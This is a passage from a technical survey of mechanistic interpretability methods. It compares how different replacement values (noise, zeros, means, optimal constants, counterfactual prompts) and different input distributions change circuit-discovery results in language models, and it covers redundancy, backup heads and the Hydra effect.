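All of the detected heads belong to the circuit that Wang and colleagues found, so the two methods mainly differ in which heads they miss. However, noise made one head in the first layer appear to hurt performance, although it normally helps by signalling that a name has occurred twice. Zhang and Nanda found that this head's usual attention pattern largely disappeared under noise. They suspect this happened because the head reads the noisy embedding directly.

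Noise also disrupted the name movers' attention. On unaltered prompts, they gave an average of 0.58 of their attention to the correct name. Token replacement preserved this pattern with the roles of the two names switched, but after noise they gave 0.26 to one name and 0.21 to the other. Zhang and Nanda then restored the heads that steer the name movers. This recovered 1.04 of the logit difference after token replacement but only 0.49 after noise, where 1 is full recovery. The noise had evidently disturbed something besides those heads.

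They recommend token replacement where possible, with noise as a fallback when no similar subject has the same number of tokens. The attention patterns support this recommendation better than the height of the peaks does, because nobody knows how high the peak for factual recall should be. Token replacement gave the sharper peak in some arithmetic tasks on another model, GPT-J.

Noise gave the sharper picture for Zhang and Nanda's MLP layers, but it gave the flatter one for the attention layers that Li and Janson tested. They repeated causal tracing on GPT-2 XL but replaced the subject's embeddings with a trained constant instead of adding noise. Restoring attention layers 30–34 at the last token then recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, whereas the highest recovery with noise was 20.2%. In windows centred on layers 15–23, the average recovery was 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with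 noise.

### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson argue that replacing an activation can damage a model's performance in two ways. The first is deletion, in which later layers lose the information about the input that the original activation carried. The second, which they call spoofing, occurs when the new value inserts misleading information. This may make the model treat the input as a different one, or it may conflict with the other components in a way that never occurred in training. They think only deletion reflects what the component contributed.

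They illustrate the difference with a classifier that has two possible inputs and uses one component to tell them apart. It outputs probabilities of (1, 0) on the first input and (0, 1) on the second. If the component's information disappeared and the classifier responded rationally, it would output (0.5, 0.5). The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original prediction, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, would be $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If a researcher instead inserts the activation from the other input, the component also fails to identify the input correctly, but the classifier gives the wrong answer probability 1 and the divergence is infinite.

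Li and Janson's solution is to replace the activation with the constant that does the least damage. Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the loss, which here is the KL divergence between the altered model's prediction and the original one, and define

$$g(a) = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim D}\left[\mathcal{L}\left(f(X_{[A \leftarrow a]}),\, f(X)\right)\right], \qquad a^* = \arg\min_a g(a)$$

where $D$ is the distribution of prompts for the task. The loss gap is the expected loss after the replacement minus the loss of the full model, which is zero because the full model matches itself. Optimal ablation therefore has a loss gap of $g(a^*)$.

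No other total ablation has a smaller loss gap. Any total ablation uses a replacement $R$, possibly random, that is independent of the input. We can therefore hold $R$ fixed at a value $a$ and average over the inputs, which gives $g(a)$. The loss gap is the average of $g(R)$ over the values of $R$. Since $g(a)$ is at least $g(a^*)$ for every $a$, this average is too. This result covers zero ablation, mean ablation and resampling, but not Gaussian noise or matched counterfactuals, which can keep information about $x$.

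Mean ablation is a special case, since $a^*$ is the mean when the rest of the network is linear in the component, with coefficients independent of its activation, and the loss is squared distance. Real networks are nonlinear, so Li and Janson search for $a^*$ by gradient descent, starting from the mean. In practice, this yields a good constant but not necessarily the best one.

The choice of replacement makes a large difference on IOI. For the median head or MLP block in GPT-2 small, the loss gap under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the gap under zero ablation, 17.7% of the gap under resampling and 33.0% of the gap under mean ablation. Optimal ablation's ranking of components also had the highest correlation with the ranking from counterfactual inputs, at 0.907. This is only weak evidence that optimal ablation is the better measure, because Li and Janson also argue that counterfactual inputs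 include some spoofing.

If two methods both remove everything the component conveys about the input, and one does more damage, the extra damage can't come from the removal. This is a strong argument against attributing a large effect under zero ablation or resampling to lost information. But it doesn't show that the lowest loss gap is entirely due to deletion, so even that gap may not be the right measure of importance. Li and Janson acknowledge that if a component always conveys strong and exact information, there may be no neutral value to replace it with.

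The constant can also hide some of what the component did. It carries no information about the individual prompt, but training fits it to the whole set of prompts. Suppose the classifier's first input occurs 95% of the time and the constant can make the classifier output any probabilities. The best constant makes it output (0.95, 0.05), with an expected loss of about 0.20 instead of 0.69. The component does the same work as before but looks less important because one answer is more common. Li and Janson also accept that the constants may bring out mechanisms the model did not previously use for the task. They consider this unlikely for complex tasks, since keeping many spare mechanisms would waste the network's capacity.

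A component with the same output on every prompt has a loss gap of zero, because the best constant is the one it already produces. Deleting it could still ruin the model's predictions. The lowest loss gap measures how well the model could do without the component's information about the input, which is what Li and Janson ask. Somebody who plans to delete the component needs the result of zero ablation.

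### When zeros recovered circuits better

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) found in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* that replacing activations with zeros, though destructive, is not always a bad way to find circuits. Their algorithm, ACDC, starts at the output and works backwards through the connections between components. It replaces the activation passing along each connection, and permanently removes the connection if the KL divergence from the full model rises by less than a chosen threshold. They ran ACDC both with zeros and with activations from altered prompts, and compared the remaining connections with circuits from earlier work.

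The comparison used the area under the ROC curve, where 1 means the algorithm perfectly separates the circuit's connections from the rest and 0.5 means it does no better than guessing.

| Task | Altered prompts | Zeros |
|---|---|---|
| Completing Python documentation | 0.982 | 0.906 |
| Choosing a later year | 0.853 | 0.701 |
| IOI | 0.869 | 0.539 |
| Compiled model: proportion of a letter | 0.679 | 1.000 |
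| Compiled model: reversing a list | 0.200 | 1.000 |

A program called tracr compiled a known algorithm directly into the weights of each of the last two models, so they did not learn their tasks. ACDC used squared error on them instead of KL divergence, and it recovered both circuits perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros. A likely reason is that zero is a neutral value in such a model, because no later layer has adapted to a component's usual output. Zeros did worse on the three language tasks, and on IOI the result was close to guessing. The known circuits for these tasks may also contain errors, since researchers found them by hand and partly with counterfactual inputs.

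Conmy and colleagues also tested induction, a task in which the model continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. They had no list of correct connections for this task, so they measured how closely each circuit matched the full model. ACDC and two rival methods all found circuits with generally lower loss when they replaced activations with zeros. Conmy and colleagues could not explain this result, but they suggest that models contain components that work against the right answer, and that zeros may disrupt these more.

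A later result makes this more plausible. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) studied Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on low-resource languages, and used zero ablation to check its main results, which came from mean ablation. For several languages in the larger model, keeping only the heads with near-zero importance scores preserved more accuracy than keeping only the circuit. Yet zeroing those heads in the full model did much less harm than zeroing the circuit. The paper concludes that a good score under zero ablation can come from removing heads that interfere with the task, or from redundancy.

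Another reason not to read the lower loss as better circuit recovery is that Conmy and colleagues saw the same advantage for zeros in a network whose weights they had shuffled, which had no learned induction circuit to find. The two rival methods could also reduce the loss in this network when run with zeros, and the researchers took this as a sign that these methods were more prone to finding circuits that don't exist.

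### Activations that the network never produces

A common objection to replacing activations with zeros, means or noise is that this pushes the network off distribution, into a state that no real input would cause. The later layers never learned to handle such states, so the damage may reflect their failure to process them correctly rather than the component's role. Conmy and colleagues cite Chan and colleagues (2022) for this argument against zeros and means. Mueller and colleagues give the same reason for using counterfactual inputs, which set a component only to values it would actually take.

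Li and Janson reply that this standard is too strict for components inside a network. The value of one neuron in a layer can almost always be worked out from the others, so overwriting it with a realistic value from another prompt still creates a combination that no input would produce. Almost every intervention is off distribution in this sense, including patching from a matched prompt. Marginal Shapley values have a similar problem because they combine realistic features into impossible inputs.

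Li and Janson propose asking whether the replacement gives later layers false information. A realistic value can do a lot of harm if it makes the model respond to the wrong prompt, while an unusual value does none if later layers treat it like the original. This seems a better test than realism, but it is harder to apply because an experiment measures only the total damage, not the part caused by false information. Training the network with dropout, which switches off random components during training, could help because later layers would learn to treat zero as "no information". But this changes the model being explained, and Li and Janson expect it to spread the computation over many redundant components.

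Realistic values offer even less protection when a researcher replaces only part of an activation. Many studies look for a direction in activation space that represents a concept, and then patch along that direction alone. Makelov and colleagues (2023) showed that this can produce what they called an interpretability illusion. A small example shows how. Suppose a component's activation has two coordinates, $(u, d)$:

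- $u$ is 1 on English prompts and −1 on French ones, but the later layers ignore it.
- $d$ is 0 on every prompt, and the output equals $d$.

The component has no effect on any real prompt. Replacing the whole English activation $(1, 0)$ with the French one $(-1, 0)$ leaves the output at 0. Now suppose that a researcher patches only the direction $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The English activation has a projection of $1/\sqrt{2}$ on $v$ and the French one has $-1/\sqrt{2}$. Moving the English activation along $v$ until the projections match gives

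$$(1, 0) - \sqrt{2}\,v = (1, 0) - (1, 1) = (0, -1)$$

and the output changes from 0 to −1. It looks as though the direction carries information about the language to the output. In fact $u$ differs between the languages without affecting anything, and $d$ can affect the output but never varies. The patch joined the two by setting $d$ to a value that it never has.

Wu and colleagues (2024) replied that the technical definition of an illusion is too broad, because it also counts intuitive and desirable explanations as illusions. They argued that the illusions Makelov and colleagues found in practice came from how that team trained and evaluated the directions. The reply gives a reason to expect the problem less often, but the arithmetic above still holds. Patching the whole component reveals the mistake in the example, but this check is less decisive in a real network, where the rest of the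 component may have its own effects.

### How EAP-IG uses the counterfactual input

*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) notes that patching $k$ components on $n$ prompts takes on the order of $nk$ runs of the model. Attribution patching approximates the results with less computation. It computes the gradient of the metric with respect to every component in one backward pass, and multiplies each gradient by $A(x) - A(x')$, as in the linear formula above. Edge attribution patching (EAP) does this for the connection between an earlier component $u$ and a later component $v$, multiplying the change in $u$'s output by the metric's gradient with respect to $v$'s input.

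A gradient at a single point can be misleading for the same reason as with input features: it may be zero where the output has levelled off. EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) therefore averages gradients between the two prompts. Let $e$ and $e'$ be the token embeddings of the original and counterfactual prompts, and let $z_v$ be the input to component $v$. With $m$ steps, the score is

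$$\left(A_u(x) - A_u(x')\right)\cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=0}^{m-1} \left.\frac{\partial M}{\partial z_v}\right|_{e' + \frac{j}{m}(e - e')}.$$

The counterfactual prompt supplies both the activation that we subtract and the starting point of the path along which we average the gradients. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) notes that, as a result, EAP-IG with $m = 1$ takes its only gradient at the counterfactual input, while ordinary EAP takes its gradient at the original input, so the two scores can differ even though each uses one gradient.

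Changing the counterfactual therefore changes both factors. If $u$ has the same activation on both prompts, the first factor is zero and the connection gets no credit however many steps are used, just as a black pixel gets none from a black baseline. The average also includes gradients at points between the two sets of embeddings, and these points usually don't correspond to real text. EAP-IG generally approximates patching more closely than EAP does, but only patching from the chosen counterfactual prompt.

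Using a real prompt as the counterfactual does keep the baselines consistent across layers, because the model computes each layer's baseline from the one before. Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a post defending integrated gradients for attributing one layer's activations to another's, says it has no principled way to choose a baseline activation. Even the mean, which seems a natural choice, is inconsistent across layers, because feeding a layer the mean of the previous layer often gives a result different from its own mean. The credits then fail to add up from one layer to the next. Zero has the same problem with functions such as the sigmoid, which outputs 0.5 when its input is 0.

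### Comparisons on newer models

Mueller and colleagues' benchmark covers models up to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. According to *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, its two best attribution methods are EAP and EAP-IG, both with counterfactual activations. This is useful evidence for counterfactual inputs, but the test isn't neutral, because the benchmark also scores a circuit by replacing everything outside it with counterfactual activations. This gives an advantage to methods that use the same replacement. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline has a similar advantage when the deletion test sets pixels to zero.

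*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that whether an effect appears can depend on the replacement. The study extracted circuits from separate bands of inputs and tested whether each circuit worked better on its own band. With resampled activations, circuits had a small advantage on their own band in every model ($p \leq 0.028$), which could suggest that the model uses specialised circuits for different inputs. The advantage was not statistically significant in any model with mean ablation ($p$ between 0.09 and 0.21), and it disappeared when activations were replaced with zeros. The paper concludes that the advantage came from the resampled activations, not from specialisation.

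The mean ablation result is more informative than the zero ablation result. In models with at least 410 million parameters, zeroing individual connections reduced accuracy to at most 0.5%, so the circuits' accuracies could hardly differ. With mean ablation, the circuits kept 14% to 68% accuracy on the band they came from. Even with mean ablation, a $p$-value of 0.09 doesn't show that the advantage is absent.

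Mean ablation can also have too little effect to distinguish components. In a pilot using problems from a mathematics competition, *Thinking Sparks!* mean-ablated groups of five heads in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, and often found little difference between the groups. The study therefore used zero ablation, and treats a large effect only as evidence that the model needs the heads when the alternative is to remove them completely. It leaves tests with counterfactual, resampled and optimal values for future work.

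These studies use different models, tasks and metrics, so they don't establish a general ranking of replacement values. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) doesn't need such a ranking because it defines a circuit's output only for a given patching setting, which specifies the activations or connections to replace and the source of the new values. Under that definition, the same set of heads can make different predictions on the same prompt, depending on whether activations outside the set are replaced with means or with counterfactual activations.

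## Which inputs the effect is averaged over

Even with a fixed replacement value, a component's average effect depends on which prompts go into the average. A circuit study uses prompts at three stages, and papers often call the prompts at every stage "the dataset".

### Three input distributions

- The discovery distribution is the set of prompts on which a researcher measures effects to decide what belongs in the circuit.
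- The counterfactual distribution supplies the activations that replace those outside the circuit.
- The evaluation distribution is the set of prompts on which the researcher compares the finished circuit with the full model.

Wang and colleagues used IOI prompts for discovery and evaluation, but took the means they used as replacements from other sentences. The evaluation prompts can also differ from the discovery prompts. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tests the circuit on prompts that mention the right name three times and the wrong name twice. A circuit that only suppressed the most repeated name would answer these prompts incorrectly.

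*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition, based on Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, that fixed all three distributions. Participants found circuits on a public training set, and the organisers scored them on private IOI prompts whose names and objects did not appear in the public data. Every prompt came with its own counterfactual. The score measures the distance from the full model across circuits of different sizes, with 0 for a perfect match. In GPT-2 small, EAP-IG scored 0.03 and a random choice of connections scored 0.75. A circuit found with some names and objects can therefore work with others, at least when each prompt still has a matched counterfactual.

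Changing the counterfactuals can make a large difference. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the worst failures of published circuits. For each of three tasks, they drew 1,000 prompts and 1,000 counterfactual prompts and paired every prompt with every counterfactual, giving a million pairs. For each pair, they ran the circuit with counterfactual activations on every connection outside it and computed the KL divergence between the circuit's prediction and the full model's. They repeated the test with matched pairs like those in earlier work. In a matched IOI pair, the two prompts share the same place and object and differ only in the names.

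| Task | Mean KL divergence, free pairs | Mean KL divergence, matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 0.59 |
| Completing Python documentation | 3.91 | 1.38 |
| Choosing a later year | 2.09 | 0.08 |

The circuits are the same in both columns, but the IOI circuit's measured divergence from the full model is almost nine times as high with free pairs. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend the free pairs by pointing out that the accepted explanation of IOI involves only the names. If that explanation were complete, changing the place and object outside the circuit would do no harm. The higher divergence suggests that components outside the circuit pass on information about the place or object that affects the prediction. However, KL divergence covers the whole vocabulary, so a shift in probability towards "them" counts against the circuit here, although it might not change the logit difference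 between the two names, which Wang and colleagues set out to explain.

The average also hides the worst cases. For the prompt "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to", the full model ranked "Tiffany" first, but with one of the free counterfactuals the circuit ranked "them" first, and the divergence was 14.64. Matched pairs lowered the average but did not remove such outliers, the worst of which was more than 15 standard deviations above the mean.

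A researcher who wants to make a claim about nearly all prompts can estimate a high percentile of the divergence instead of its mean. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate how many samples this takes. With 1,049 independent samples, the 99.5th percentile of the sample has a 95% chance of being at least as high as the true 99th percentile. This guarantee holds only for the distribution that the samples came from. Their IOI dataset has eight objects, and they suspect that the circuit could do very badly on others.

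### The reference class of a prompt

In philosophy, the reference class problem is that we can classify the same event in various ways, and its probability can change with the classification (Hájek, 2007, *The reference class problem is your problem too*). For example, a person's chance of dying within a year may differ depending on whether we consider people of the same age, in the same job or with the same illness. Hájek argues that some version of the problem arises for all the main interpretations of probability, although many philosophers treat it as a problem only for theories that define probability as a frequency.

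The prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" belongs to several classes: English sentences, sentences with a repeated name, indirect object identification (IOI) prompts, and IOI prompts in which the correct name comes first. A head may have a different average effect in each class, and nothing about the prompt itself makes one of these averages the correct one.

Unlike in probability, we can measure a head's effect in a single case by running the model twice on the same prompt, once we have fixed the replacement value. The reference class matters when we use that measurement to predict what the head does on other prompts.

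The choice of reference class also matters when we try to explain a failure. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso noticed that the IOI circuit's worst prompts often involve a kiss or a necklace, and suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active only in romantic contexts. But the ten worst pairs they list contain only six different prompts, and three of those mention a basketball. In all six, a character with a man's name gives something to a character with a woman's name. The class of failures could therefore be defined by the object or by the names. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso report further evidence for the romantic pattern, but these ten pairs can't separate the two explanations.

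Some choices that define a class are easy to overlook. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) defines IOI as an equal mix of prompts in which the right name comes first and prompts in which it comes second, and keeps only those that the model answers correctly. The two orders therefore count equally, though one may be more common in ordinary text. Keeping only correct answers excludes the prompts on which components that favour the wrong name may matter most.

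### Attributions for a single prompt

A researcher can avoid choosing a class by explaining one prompt at a time. The distribution $B$ in the effect formula then puts all its weight on a single prompt $x$, so the average effect is $s(S,x)$.

Attribution graphs take this approach. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen et al., 2025) replaces a model's MLP blocks with a trained substitute whose units are easier to interpret. For a given prompt, the graph shows how much each active unit contributes to later units and to the output. The calculation holds fixed the attention patterns and normalisation factors from the original run, along with the part of the MLP output that the substitute fails to reproduce. With these fixed, the contributions add up exactly. But the graph doesn't explain why a head attended to one word rather than another, and its numbers may be wrong for changes large enough to alter the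 attention patterns.

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) trace the attention itself in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*. Their method, ACC++, starts from the components that directly affect the answer's logit. When one of these is a head that attends from one token to another, ACC++ divides the head's input into signals. Each signal is the part of one earlier component's output that lies along one of the directions the head responds to. ACC++ ranks the signals with integrated gradients and removes them in that order until the attention falls below a threshold. It adds the components that produced the removed signals to the circuit, then traces the attention of any heads among them in the same way.

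ACC++ needs only one run of the model and no counterfactual prompt. It still has a baseline, because removing a signal amounts to setting its contribution to zero while the remaining signals keep their values from that run. ACC++ does not trace what led an MLP block to write a signal, a limitation roughly opposite to that of an attribution graph.

We can't tell from explaining a single prompt which others the model handles the same way. Franco and colleagues traced a separate circuit for every IOI prompt that the model answered correctly, then grouped similar circuits. The prompts used both name orders and 15 wordings. In GPT-2 small, the circuits divided cleanly into one group for each name order, with no clear grouping by wording. In Pythia-160M, they formed a larger number of small groups that followed the wording. A useful way of classifying prompts for one model may therefore be a poor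 one for another.

The groups in GPT-2 small had different lists of components, and even a name mover head that appeared in both received very different signals in each. When the right name came second, four earlier heads marked it with a signal that a language model described as "second item in a parallel pair". When the right name came first, the name mover head relied on more general cues about sentence structure. Franco and colleagues treat these descriptions as suggestive, and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small had a description that passed their statistical test.

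An equal mix of the two orders would average over these two ways of finding the name. An earlier head with an effect of 1 on one order and 0 on the other would have an average effect of 0.5, which is not its effect on any prompt.

Franco and colleagues found another level of grouping in mGPT, a multilingual model. Its circuits for English, Spanish, French and Portuguese prompts separated first by name order and then by language. The less closely related two languages were, the more their circuits differed (correlation 0.88), but four languages give only six pairs to compare.

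### Carrying an effect to new inputs

If we know the average effect in each class, we can predict it for a new mix of the same classes. Let $D$ be the distribution on which we measured the effect, $D'$ the new one, and $P_{D'}(c)$ the share of class $c$ in $D'$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{D'}[s] = \sum_c P_{D'}(c)\, \mathbb{E}_D[s \mid c].$$

Suppose a head's effect is 2.0 on questions and 0.5 on statements. If 80% of the prompts are questions, its average effect is $0.8 \times 2.0 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 1.7$. If only 20% are questions, it is $0.2 \times 2.0 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.8$. The head works the same way in both cases, and only the mix of prompts differs. Two papers that reported 1.7 and 0.8 for this head would not contradict each other if each stated its mix.

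This reweighting assumes that the average effect within each class is the same in both distributions. It also requires every class in the new mix to have occurred in the old one, since otherwise there is no measurement to reweight. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) connects this kind of problem to transportability, the part of causal inference that studies when an effect measured in one population holds in another.

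The assumption can fail when the prompts within a class change. Suppose that half of the original questions were short, with an effect of 3, and half were long, with an effect of 1, which gives the average of 2.0. If 90% of the new questions are long, their average effect is 1.2, and the average for the mix with 20% questions is 0.64 instead of the predicted 0.8. Treating short and long questions as separate classes would correct this error, but the questions within each class could still differ in other ways. Finer classes also contain fewer prompts, so their averages are less certain.

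Reweighting can also fail because the replacement value depends on the mix. In the toy model from the first section, component $b$ was 3 on English prompts and −1 on French ones. With equal numbers of both, its mean is 1, so mean ablation gives effects of 2 and −2. Reweighting these for a mix that is 80% English predicts an average effect of $0.8 \times 2 + 0.2 \times (-2) = 1.2$. But the mean of $b$ over the new mix is 2.2, and using it changes the effects to 0.8 and −3.2, which average to 0. The prediction of 1.2 is correct only if we keep replacing $b$ with the old mean of 1. Zero ablation avoids this problem, and so do counterfactual prompts if their pairing with the originals stays the same.

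Faithfulness percentages are ratios, so to calculate one for a given mix of inputs, we have to reweight the logit differences first and then divide. Suppose a model's logit difference is 4 on questions and 1 on statements, and a circuit keeps 3.6 (90%) and 0.5 (50%) of these. On an equal mix, the average is 2.5 for the model and 2.05 for the circuit, so the circuit's faithfulness is 82%, whereas averaging the two percentages would give 70%.

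Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could suggest more than the evidence supported. A common pattern was to test a finding on a single distribution and then generalise beyond it. They partly blame the field's unsettled vocabulary, and their count depends on how strongly one reads verbs such as "encodes".

The formula can predict an effect on new inputs, but only an experiment can confirm the prediction. *Mechanistic Tomography* (Erramilli, 2026) treats a component's effect as an average over contexts and recommends testing estimates in the contexts where they will be used. The tests should also use interventions of the intended size, because an estimate from very small changes may not hold for larger ones.

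### Different circuits for the same computation

The groups that Franco and colleagues found show that circuits can differ between classes of prompts. But two circuits can contain different connections and still carry out the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou and colleagues tested for this by varying how common the prompt's words were while keeping the task the same.

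In the word-copying task, each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten more words, and then the first five again, and the model had to predict the target. Bayat Makou and colleagues counted how often each token occurs in the Pythia models' training text and chose four frequency bands. Each band had 703 lowercase words, with the same distribution of word lengths. A control sample drew from all four bands in proportion to how common the words were. The counterfactual prompts replaced the five repeated words with random ones from the same band.

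They then ran ACDC on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They repeated the extraction three times for each band and the control sample, using new prompts each time, which produced 75 circuits.

The circuits did differ by band. The overlap between two circuits is the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either. In every model, it was slightly higher for circuits from the same band than for circuits from different bands. In Pythia-1.4b, the largest model, the averages were 0.385 and 0.366. On average, 27.2% of the connections in this model appeared for all four bands and the control sample, compared with 73.7% in the smallest model. From the connections alone, one might conclude that larger models have specialised circuits for rare and common words.

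To test this, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the connections that appeared in all five conditions (the four bands and the control sample). They then added the connections found in only one condition and measured how much accuracy rose on each condition. In Pythia-1.4b, accuracy rose by 0.756 on the condition the added connections came from and by 0.733 on the others. Across the five models, the gain on other conditions was 81% to 97% as large as the gain on the original one. Adding the same number of random connections raised accuracy by less than 0.03. The supposedly specialised connections therefore helped with copying in general. Their small remaining advantage on their own band was no longer significant under mean ablation, as the previous section described.

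In the four models with more than 70 million parameters, the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Requiring a connection to appear in all five was too strict. In Pythia-1.4b, the connections that met this requirement kept only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy.

This may be because, when two routes can do the same job, a small difference in the prompts determines which one ACDC keeps. Repeated extractions from the same band also differed. In Pythia-1.4b, only 21% to 27% of the connections appeared in all three extractions, but the circuits worked about as well on one another's prompts as on their own.

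Bayat Makou and colleagues also swapped the residual stream at the last position between prompts. In the models above 70 million parameters, the model predicted the other prompt's target at least 94% of the time, and whether the two prompts came from the same band made almost no difference. But the swap worked best in late layers, where the stream may already contain the answer, so the result may reflect how the model represents the answer more than how it found it.

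### Testing the test

Finding broad transfer would be uninformative if the method always found it, so Bayat Makou and colleagues built a positive control, a case known to contain two mechanisms. They trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. After one starting token, the model had to copy a word from the prompt. After another, it had to ignore the prompt and use a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, removing attention heads damaged only the copying rule and removing MLP blocks damaged only the memorised one.

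In those six models, circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.789 on average and transferred almost perfectly to one another's prompts. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.211, and the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. The method can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least in small models built to have them.

In a repeat of the main comparison on a second task, the model had to choose "is" or "are" to agree with a noun. The connections specific to one band again transferred well to the other bands, where their gains were 94% to 99% as large as on their own band. Pythia-410m was the only model whose circuits did significantly better on their own band, by 1.9 percentage points.

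The conclusions apply to one family of models, two tasks and one property of the inputs. On the copying task, the test could reliably detect only advantages of at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. ACDC keeps or removes a connection at all prompt positions together, so the study could miss bands that use the same connection at different positions. The study also did not look for separate features inside a component.

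The counterfactuals came from the same frequency band as the original prompt, so the activations outside the circuit could still indicate whether the words were rare or common. If the model used that information, a component that carried it could look unnecessary, just as patching misses anything that two matched prompts share. Counterfactuals from a different band would test this.

The evaluation inputs can change a circuit's score even if the mechanism is the same. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits from the two lower frequency bands had 92.1% accuracy on the two higher ones, but circuits from the higher bands had only 71.7% on the lower ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, because the circuits for rarer words contained more connections. Testing a circuit only on common words would overestimate how well it copies rare ones. The full models also reached their final answers in later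 layers when the words were rare.

### What changes when the inputs change

These results weaken the case for treating each of Franco and colleagues' groups as a separate mechanism. The groups are based on differences in structure, and Bayat Makou and colleagues note that nobody had tested whether circuits transfer from one group to another. The obvious test would be to take a circuit found on prompts where the right name comes first and run it on prompts where it comes second.

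However, we have more reason to expect a real difference between name orders than between frequency bands, because the rule for copying is the same for rare and common words. When the right name moves from first to second place, a signal that marks the second name becomes useful. Franco and colleagues found such a signal feeding the name mover head in only one of the two groups. They did not swap the signals between groups, so we don't know whether the head could use either signal on both kinds of prompt.

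Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso compared outputs, so the objection about structure doesn't apply to the failures they found. On some ordinary IOI prompts, the circuit and the full model gave different answers even with matched counterfactuals. They report that in the worst cases the circuit confidently repeated the giver's name or produced a name from the counterfactual prompt, while the full model answered correctly.

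## Redundant components and degrees of responsibility

In the toy model from the first section, the output was a sum, so each component had the same effect whatever the other one did. Suppose instead that the output is 1 if component $A$ or component $B$ is active and 0 otherwise, and that both are active. Ablating either one alone changes nothing, because the other is still active. A researcher who ablated one component at a time would conclude that neither matters, although ablating both reduces the output to 0.

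Philosophers call an effect overdetermined when it has several causes at once, each sufficient by itself. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) illustrates this with a standard example in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same time. In a related case, preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle. Billy's rock hits nothing, but it would have broken the bottle if Suzy hadn't thrown hers.

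### Noising and denoising

Heimersheim and Nanda use two small circuits to show that noising and denoising give different results when components are redundant. Noising copies activations from the counterfactual run into the original run, and denoising does the reverse. Let $A$ and $B$ both be 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the counterfactual prompt.

| Circuit | Original output | After noising $A$ | Counterfactual output | After denoising $A$ |
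|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ AND $B$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $A$ OR $B$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Noising one component at a time finds both inputs of the AND circuit and misses both inputs of the OR circuit, while denoising does the opposite. This is because noising tests whether input $A$ is necessary when input $B$ keeps its original value, and denoising tests whether $A$ is sufficient when $B$ has its counterfactual value.

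Sufficiency in this sense can also overstate how much a component does. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Denoising the neuron alone restores "Prize", because its saved activation was computed from the head's output. Noising shows that the head is necessary too.

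A preempted component can escape both tests. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, give a toy model in which the output is $y = x + f$. The main component $x$ normally equals the input signal $u$, and the backup is

$$f = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x = u \\ u & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

On every unaltered run $f$ is 0, so patching it from one prompt to another replaces 0 with 0. Setting $x$ to 0 doesn't change the output either, because $f$ then becomes $u$. To find out what $f$ does, we have to set $x$ to 0 and then see how the output changes when we also hold $f$ at 0.

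### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Real models contain components that behave somewhat like $f$. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues identified eight backup name mover heads, which compensate when the three main name movers are ablated. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ablating the three main heads lowered the logit difference of 2.57 by only 0.28. Ablating the backups as well caused 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects.

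To find such backups, Gong and colleagues measure each head's effect in the intact model and again after removing the main heads, then rank the heads by how much the effect grows. Removing $A$ raises the effect of $B$ from 0 to 1 in the OR circuit and lowers it from 1 to 0 in the AND circuit. On IOI, this ranking separated the known backups from other heads with an area under the ROC curve of 0.941, compared with 0.603 for ordinary single ablation and 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. Gong and colleagues also prove that a perfectly dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model as a component that does nothing.

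The ranking requires the researcher to know which heads to remove first. When Gong and colleagues instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the area fell to 0.40, slightly worse than guessing. The backups therefore respond specifically to the loss of the name movers rather than to any damage of that size.

Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout during training had produced the backups. McGrath and colleagues found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout, which rules out dropout as a general explanation. They replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with activations from other factual prompts. They compared the direct effect on the answer's logit, measured with all other components frozen, to the total effect, measured with later components allowed to change.

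For most layers and prompts, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than its direct effect, even though later layers also lose an input. When some layers were ablated, a later attention layer contributed more to the answer, which McGrath and colleagues named the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers that normally lower the logit of the leading answer also lowered it less. When middle layers were ablated, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

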